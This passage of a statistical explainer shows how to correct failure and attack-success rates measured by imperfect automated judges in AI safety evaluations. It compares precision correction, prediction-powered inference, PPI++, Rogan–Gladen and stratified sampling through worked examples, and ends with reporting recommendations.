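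### Why multiplying by precision isn't enough

A simpler correction is to multiply the share of outputs the classifier flags by its precision, which is the share of flagged outputs that people confirm as failures. *A Coin Flip for Safety* does this for attack success rates. This method suits studies in which people read only the flagged outputs, because estimating precision requires no other labels.

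The result is the share of outputs that are both real failures and flagged, which equals TPR · α. It excludes false positives, but it also excludes the failures that the evaluator missed. Precision is 38/46 for model A above and 45/60 for model B, so the corrected rates are 38% and 45%. Both are below the true rate of 50%, and the models still seem to differ because the evaluator misses more of model A's failures.

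The missing part is easy to write down:

α = p · (share of flagged outputs that are failures) + (1 − p) · (share of unflagged outputs that are failures)

Multiplying the share of outputs flagged by the classifier's precision estimates only the failures it caught. The share it missed is unknown unless some unflagged outputs are also labeled, so a precision-corrected rate is best read as a lower bound.

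Precision for single responses also can't be applied as is to goals with many attempts. Suppose people confirm 22% of flagged responses, and five responses for one goal are flagged. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one is a real failure is 1 − 0.78⁵, or 71%. Multiplying the goal-level success rate by 22% would then make the estimate far too low. *A Coin Flip for Safety* recommends collecting several flagged responses per goal, which lets people check more than one.

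### Combining a few human labels with many flags

Prediction-powered inference, or PPI, uses a small human-labelled sample to measure the evaluator's average error, then subtracts that error from the evaluator's result on a large sample. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed it for any science in which machine predictions are cheap and careful measurements are scarce. It doesn't require separate estimates of TPR and FPR:

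estimate = flagged rate in the large sample − (flagged rate − human failure rate, both in the small sample)

Its 95% confidence interval is:

estimate ± 1.96 · √(s² / n + v² / N)

Here n is the number of human-labelled outputs, and N is the number with only classifier labels. The variance of the classifier's errors is s² (counting a false alarm as +1, a miss as −1 and a correct label as 0), and the variance of its labels is v².

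The basic method assumes that both samples are drawn at random from the same population of outputs and that the evaluator wasn't trained on the human labels used for the correction. If it was, its errors on them will look too small, and as *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) warns, the interval will be too narrow. If both assumptions hold, a bad evaluator widens the interval but doesn't invalidate it.

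Suppose a researcher has 10,200 outputs from one model under one attack. A classifier labels all of them, and people label a random 200.

| The 200 human-labelled outputs | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures | 32 | 8 | 40 |
| Harmless | 16 | 144 | 160 |
| Total | 48 | 152 | 200 |

The classifier flags 2,600 of the other 10,000 outputs, or 26%. In the small sample, it flagged 24% and people judged 20% to be failures, so it overstated the rate by 4 points. The PPI estimate is therefore 26% − 4 points = 22%. The variance of the errors is 24/200 − 0.04² ≈ 0.118, and the variance of the classifier's labels is 0.26 × 0.74 ≈ 0.192, which gives an interval of 22% ± 4.8 points.

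The table compares this result with other ways of using the same data.

| Method | Estimated failure rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier's flags, uncorrected | 26.0% | 25.1% to 26.9% |
| Flags multiplied by precision (32/48) | 17.3% | 13.8% to 20.8% |
| The 200 human labels alone | 20.0% | 14.5% to 25.5% |
| Rogan–Gladen (TPR 80%, FPR 10%) | 22.9% | 16.2% to 29.5% |
| PPI | 22.0% | 17.2% to 26.8% |
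| PPI++ | 21.2% | 17.0% to 25.4% |

The uncorrected rate has by far the narrowest interval, but that interval accounts only for chance variation in the number of flags. Because it leaves out the classifier's errors, it can be narrow and still exclude the true failure rate.

The Rogan–Gladen interval is wider than the one from the human labels alone. Its variance has three sources:

[p(1 − p) / N + α² · TPR(1 − TPR) / n₁ + (1 − α)² · FPR(1 − FPR) / n₀] / (TPR − FPR)²

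n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of human-labelled failures and harmless outputs. With only 40 failures, the estimate of TPR is rough, and the division magnifies the uncertainty. Lee and colleagues worked out when the correction is better than using the labels for a direct human estimate. An evaluator that is equally accurate on failures and harmless outputs must be right at least 85% of the time, and more often when the true rate is far from 50%. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers, met this requirement. GPT-4.1-mini met it on another benchmark, AlpacaEval.

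Plain PPI can also do worse than the human labels alone when the evaluator is poor. *PPI++* (2023) fixes this with a weight, λ, that sets how much the estimate relies on the evaluator:

estimate = human failure rate + λ · (flagged rate in the large sample − flagged rate in the small sample)

With λ = 0 the method uses only the human labels, and with λ = 1 it is ordinary PPI. The data determine the best value, which is about 0.60 in this example. The resulting interval is as narrow as one from roughly 345 human labels alone, so the 10,000 classifier labels help about as much as 145 more human labels would.

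*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compared the methods on votes from Chatbot Arena, with human labels for a tenth of the data, or about 40 to 50 votes per comparison. The judges were weak, and the 90% intervals from Rogan–Gladen were 76 to 96 points wide, which is nearly useless for a quantity between 0% and 100%. The intervals were 35 to 44 points wide with plain PPI and 27 to 30 with PPI++.

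Unlike PPI, Rogan–Gladen doesn't need the labelled sample to have the same failure rate as the outputs under study. Suppose the researcher had chosen to label 100 failures and 100 harmless outputs, and the classifier had flagged 80 of the failures and 10 of the harmless ones. TPR and FPR would be unchanged, so Rogan–Gladen would still give 22.9%. But the classifier would understate the failure rate in the labelled sample by 5 points, so PPI would wrongly raise the estimate to 31%. Lee and colleagues demonstrate the same bias in simulations. PPI++ is therefore the better choice when people can label a random sample of the outputs under study. Rogan–Gladen can also use older or enriched samples, provided that the classifier's TPR and FPR are the same there.

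### Testing whether a failure rate is below a limit

A developer may only need to know whether a model's failure rate is below an agreed limit. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a hypothesis test that assumes the model is unsafe unless the data show otherwise. Researchers estimate TPR and FPR from a small human-labelled sample, then use the formula for p to convert the limit on the failure rate into a limit on the evaluator's flag rate. They lower that limit by a safety margin that covers chance variation in both the human-labelled sample and the sample the evaluator labels, and certify the model only if its flag rate is below the lowered limit.

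In the worked example, a failure limit of 30% corresponds to a flagged rate of 0.80 × 30% + 0.10 × 70%, or 31%. At the usual 5% risk of certifying an unsafe model, the margin is 4.2 points, so the flagged rate has to be below 26.8%. The observed rate is 26%, so the model passes. With a failure limit of 25%, the flagged rate would have to be below 23.5%, so the model would fail.

Like PPI, the method assumes that both samples are drawn at random from the same population of outputs. It also requires TPR to exceed FPR and researchers to choose the evaluator using separate data. If they try several evaluators on the labelled sample and keep the one that certifies the model, the 5% guarantee no longer holds.

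Feng and colleagues tested the method on toxic comments, hate speech and the safety of chatbot responses. It kept the risk of wrongly certifying a model at about 5%, and with a good evaluator it certified safe models more often than a test that used only the human labels. Tests based on PPI usually did better still. The researchers argue that their method is still useful because it shows how good the evaluator is, which helps in choosing one. An ideal test given the exact TPR and FPR always outperformed all the practical methods, and the gap shows how much uncertainty comes from estimating these rates with few labels.

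The paper describes its guarantee as holding for finite samples, but its theorem allows an extra error that shrinks only as the samples grow. The calculation relies on a normal approximation, which Feng and colleagues acknowledge may be inaccurate when failures are rare or the labelled sample is tiny. This is a serious limitation for safety testing, because developers hope to certify that failures are rare.

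### Ruling out implausible error rates

Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, estimate the failure rate and the evaluator's two error rates together. Their starting point is maximum likelihood, which looks for the values that make the observed counts most probable. For the worked example, it maximises:

32 ln(α · TPR) + 8 ln(α(1 − TPR)) + 16 ln((1 − α) · FPR) + 144 ln((1 − α)(1 − FPR)) + 2,600 ln p + 7,400 ln(1 − p)

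The first four terms come from the human-labelled outputs and the last two from the rest. Without further restrictions, the estimate is 21.2%, the same as for PPI++. Chen and colleagues prove that the two methods are equivalent in large samples when each label is yes or no.

Shen and colleagues restrict the estimates of TPR and FPR to 75% credible intervals calculated from the human labels. In the worked example, these intervals are roughly 71% to 86% for TPR and 8% to 13% for FPR. The unrestricted estimates, 82% and 11%, already lie inside them, so the restriction changes nothing. It matters when a small or unrepresentative sample would otherwise lead to an implausible pair of rates.

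The restriction makes estimates less variable but can introduce bias if a true error rate lies outside its interval. On toxic comments and chatbot responses, the method reduced the average squared error by up to about 9% compared with PPI++ and similar methods, roughly what 10% more human labels would achieve. A version that groups outputs by the evaluator's confidence and uses separate error rates for each group reduced the average squared error by up to about 30%. The gains were largest when labels were scarce. The method uses the same labels to set the intervals and to calculate the rest of the estimate, which the researchers say their theory doesn't cover.

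Their analysis also shows that when failures are rare, an error in the FPR biases the estimate more than an equal error in the TPR. The ratio of the bias from a TPR error to the bias from an equal FPR error is α / (1 − α). When 1% of outputs are failures, an error of one percentage point in the FPR therefore causes 99 times as much bias as the same error in the TPR.

### Sampling when failures are rare

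If 1% of outputs are failures, a random sample of 200 will contain about two on average and has a 13% chance of containing none. A more efficient method is to label a large share of the outputs the classifier flags and a smaller share of the rest, then weight each label by the inverse of that output's chance of selection.

Suppose a classifier flags 175 of 10,000 outputs. People label 100 of the flagged outputs and 400 of the 9,825 others.

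| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs | 175 | 9,825 |
| Labelled by people | 100 | 400 |
| Weight of each label | 1.75 | 24.6 |
| Failures found | 43 | 1 |
| Estimated failures | 75 | 25 |

The total is about 100 failures, a rate of 1%. Without the weights, the researcher would have found 44 failures in 500 labels and reported 8.8%. The classifier's error rates would also have been wrong. It would have seemed to catch 43 of 44 failures, or 98%, when the weighted estimate is about 75%, and its false positive rate would have seemed to be 12.5% instead of 1%.

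The estimate is uncertain because a quarter of the estimated failures come from a single label. Finding one failure in a sample of 400 unflagged outputs is compatible with a failure rate of anywhere from almost zero to about 1.4% among all unflagged outputs. The overall failure rate could therefore be between about 0.8% and 2.1%, before allowing for uncertainty about the flagged outputs.

Even if people had found no failures among the 400, the classifier could still have missed many. When none are found in n labels, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is approximately 3/n, which here is 0.75%, or about 74 missed failures. *Defense-as-Skill* (2026) reports a similar check on attacks against AI agents. People examined equal numbers of attacks that a judge had called successes and failures, and found errors only among the supposed successes. The paper rightly warns that this doesn't imply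 an error rate of zero among the supposed failures.

Researchers can get a more precise estimate from the same number of labels by sampling more heavily from unflagged outputs that score just below the threshold, where missed failures are likely to be common. Chen and colleagues give a general formula that divides each human correction by the output's probability of selection. The formula works only if every output has some chance of being selected, but *A Coin Flip for Safety* gave unflagged responses no chance. Even a few hundred labels for those responses would have put an upper bound on the number of missed failures.

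### What to report

Readers can check or redo a correction only if the researchers publish the numbers behind it. For example, in another field, *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to judge whether two reviewers of a scientific paper had made the same criticism. It reports both the raw and corrected rates, along with the judge's TPR of 87.1% and FPR of 3.2%. With those error rates, the correction lowers a raw rate of 5% to about 2% but hardly changes a raw rate of 20%.

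Chouldechova and colleagues ask for a precise definition of success and the evaluator's performance on each target model and type of attack. Fiedler also asks for confidence intervals and an explanation of which sources of uncertainty they cover. A sufficient report for the worked example might contain the following.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Construct | The response gives usable help with the harmful request, under a published rubric |
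| Evaluator | Name, exact version, date of scoring and any written instructions |
| Threshold and attempts | A score above 0.5 counts as a failure; one attempt per goal |
| Target and attack | One named model version, one named attack |
| Error rates for that model and attack | TPR 80% (32 of 40); FPR 10% (16 of 160) |
| Labelled sample | 200 outputs chosen at random from the same run, three raters each |
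| Raw rate | 26.0% of the other 10,000 outputs |
| Corrected rate | 21.2% (95% interval 17.0% to 25.4%), by PPI++ |

Estimating error rates separately for five models under four attacks would take 4,000 labelled outputs, at 200 for each of the 20 combinations. Even then, a TPR based on 40 failures is uncertain by about 12 percentage points in either direction. A team that can't label that many outputs can pool its labels across models, but it should say so and avoid ranking models whose rates are close.
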